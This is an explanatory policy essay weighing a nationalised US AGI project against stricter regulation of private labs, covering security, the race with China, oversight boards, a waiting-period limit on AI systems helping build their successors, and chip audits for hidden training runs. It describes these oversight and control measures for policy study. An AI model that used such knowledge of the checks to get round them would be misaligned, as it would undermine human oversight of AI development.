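If the government ran the laboratory itself, no supplier could refuse its terms. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the body that advises Congress on China, recommended something close to this in 2024. It wanted a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, so its main concern was speed. A fuller version of the argument also claims that a government project would be safer:

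1. AGI may arrive soon and would give great power to whoever controls it.
2. Private companies can't protect their models from a determined foreign state.
3. Companies that compete for customers will cut corners on safety.
4. A single government project would have better security, no commercial rivals and inspectors with clearances to see everything.
5. The government should therefore take over the development of the most advanced models.

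There is good evidence for premise 2. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. RAND also defined five levels of security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had reached even the third, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and secure computing that no company can replicate.

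But the government could share much of this without owning a laboratory. Belfield suggests that companies take advice from the security agencies as their models become more dangerous. Government ownership also does not guarantee protection against spies, who infiltrated the Manhattan Project.

Premise 3 has support from inside the industry. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI worse. A merger would end that race among American companies, but not the race with China, which the commission wanted the project to win. NASA's managers were short of time in 1967 even though the agency had no commercial rival.

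Belfield also expected frontier training to become too expensive for almost any company. He estimated that a single training run in 2030 might need about 5,000 MW of power and would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. This argument has since weakened, because the largest technology companies now plan to spend on that scale. A government project would compete with companies that can afford to continue frontier training.

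The president might therefore try to stop them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, appears to let the president take control of computing supplies, which could make advanced training outside the project impossible in practice. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could use the act this way, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

### How rival states might react

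China would have to guess what a secret American project was for. Its leaders might reasonably suspect a weapon, since the commission modelled the project on the programme that built the atomic bomb. They could respond by merging their own laboratories, stealing American models or sabotaging American data centers. Sabotage would turn a dispute about the safety of AI systems into a site-safety problem for data center workers.

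Suppose American companies are six months ahead of China, and merging them into one project would double the lead to a year. The project could then spend most of that year on safety work and still finish first. But if China merged its laboratories in response and made up eight months, the American lead would fall to four months, less than the companies had at the start. Nobody knows the real numbers. If China is already pooling its efforts, an American project would provoke less of a response.

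Belfield proposes sharing the project with allied countries and private companies. He argues that this could be more legitimate and less adversarial than a project run by one state or company. The partnership would begin with a small pilot, grow gradually if the pilot went well, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

Allies could object to a reckless decision, and their presence might reassure China. But Belfield's wider plan would also deny advanced chips to countries without certified AI regulation. China could see an alliance that controlled both the leading AI project and the chip supply as a greater threat than the United States alone.

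### Concentrated power and lost scrutiny

A single national project would also give one president control of the country's most capable AI. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an "internal power grab" among the emergencies such a project should prepare for.

Because Anthropic owned Claude, it could refuse the Pentagon's terms and take the government to court. An engineer in a government laboratory could resign in protest but could not withhold the model. Private ownership is a weak check, since the Pentagon can buy from a more willing company, and nobody elected Anthropic's founders. Still, a president who wanted to use private AI for mass surveillance would need at least one company to agree, and the others could object in public.

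Competition can also spread good safety practices. Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is plausible. The effect depends on engineers having more than one employer to choose from. In a country with one frontier laboratory, an engineer who disliked its safety rules would have to leave the field or go abroad.

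The public would lose other sources of information too. A government laboratory sells no shares, so it would not have to describe its risks to investors, as Anthropic did when it wanted to sell shares. University researchers, who can test public models for flaws, would have no access to a secret one. Inspectors with security clearances could do some of this work, and might see things that METR can't. But they would all need permission from the government that ran the project, and they could publish only what it agreed to declassify.

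### A board with the power to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards in case the government centralises AI development, without taking a position on whether it should. The most important is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the project's main decisions, such as training a new model or expanding an existing model's permissions.

The project would have to show at fixed checkpoints that it was safe to continue, rather than continuing until someone proved it was dangerous. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The board would also approve red lines on how much authority AI systems could have when doing AI research.

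Warnings from staff have to reach somebody who can act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959 and, in its first year, cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A separate channel would handle disagreements about safety. An engineer could raise a concern anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve it instead of just recording it. The AEC had no such duty in 1948, when its advisers warned about Hanford's waste.

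This board would be much stronger than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise, but it could still end up without enough members to act. If the law barred the project from training a model without the board's approval, empty seats would stop the project, which would give the president a strong reason to fill them. But if the project could go ahead unless the board objected, empty seats would remove the control.

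The board might also be less independent than it sounds. Hastings-Woodhouse counts it as part of the project's leadership, alongside executive branch officials. Its members could come to see the project's success as their own, as the AEC did with private reactors. The plan also includes an internal audit team and a separate group to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Both would add to normal government oversight, but they would work for the project they were checking.

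Another of the plan's priorities is to keep the option of giving up. If the evidence showed that nobody could build AGI safely in time, the project should abandon the race and turn to diplomacy. That is sensible, but officials Congress had hired to beat China would find it hard to report that they should stop.

### Amodei's rules for private laboratories

In November 2026 Amodei proposed to keep development in private hands and put it under stricter law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he wants:

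- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, or even training, if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human involvement.
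- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

These rules would fill several gaps in present law. They would cover models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, and evaluators would no longer need an invitation. The power to block training would go well beyond the NRC's authority over a data center's reactor, which is limited to making the reactor safe, whatever the computers are doing.

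Amodei's speed limit could be a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, its newest model could help with research all of the time with no wait, half of the time with a 60-day wait, and a quarter of the time with a 90-day wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, which on the same schedule would leave the model available almost nine-tenths of the time.

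The government would need a way to check that companies were obeying. Belfield describes how auditors could look for undeclared training runs at data centers. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't return the answer in time may be running something the company has not reported. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets. If 1% of a site's chips were in undeclared use, testing 300 randomly chosen chips would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time.

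This could reveal a hidden training run but could not enforce a waiting period by itself, because a model that helps engineers write code uses the same chips as one that answers customers' questions. An embedded evaluator would be more likely to notice the difference.

| | Single government project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Private laboratories (Amodei) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the training of a model | An expert board, with authority from Congress | The government, through a defined legal process |
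| Who would look inside | Internal auditors and a risk team, besides normal government oversight | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
| Limit on AI doing AI research | Red lines approved by the board | A waiting period |
| Response if safe AI proves impossible | Abandon the race and negotiate | Amodei says Anthropic would stop |

### Objections to Amodei's plan

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that testing and audits are fixed costs that only big laboratories can afford. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half.

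That objection depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. California exempts small companies from its heaviest duties, and Belfield favours rules based on the computing used in training partly because they would affect only a few rich developers. But VandeHei and Allen note that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. A threshold high enough to protect start-ups would miss some of those models. A fixed threshold can also go out of date. Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models had gone from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading developers.

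In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unregulated race is dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. The company could benefit if a slowdown preserved its lead. In November Amodei accepted part of the criticism, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He may be right about the rules, but he has a financial interest in them, so Congress has good reason to take advice from people who don't work for AI companies.

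The plan may also be too weak. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Barnett and Scher want governments to halt such work everywhere. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. His plan therefore rests on a version of the national-security argument, but he uses it to justify export controls on chips rather than lighter safety rules. He did delay training Anthropic's next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

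On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal, for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. This resembles the checkpoints that Hastings-Woodhouse wants for a government project. Both depend on someone who can judge the proof, and the science of testing models is still immature.

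A government that can block models could also abuse that power. The California court found that the Pentagon had already retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and an official who could stop a company's next model would have a much stronger threat. Amodei wants a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Judges could enforce that process if they could see the evidence, but officials might withhold it by claiming the state-secrets privilege, as the Air Force did over Area 51.

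Congress has had proposals to work from since at least June, when *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) noted a bipartisan draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Congress had passed no new AI law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that some Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats.
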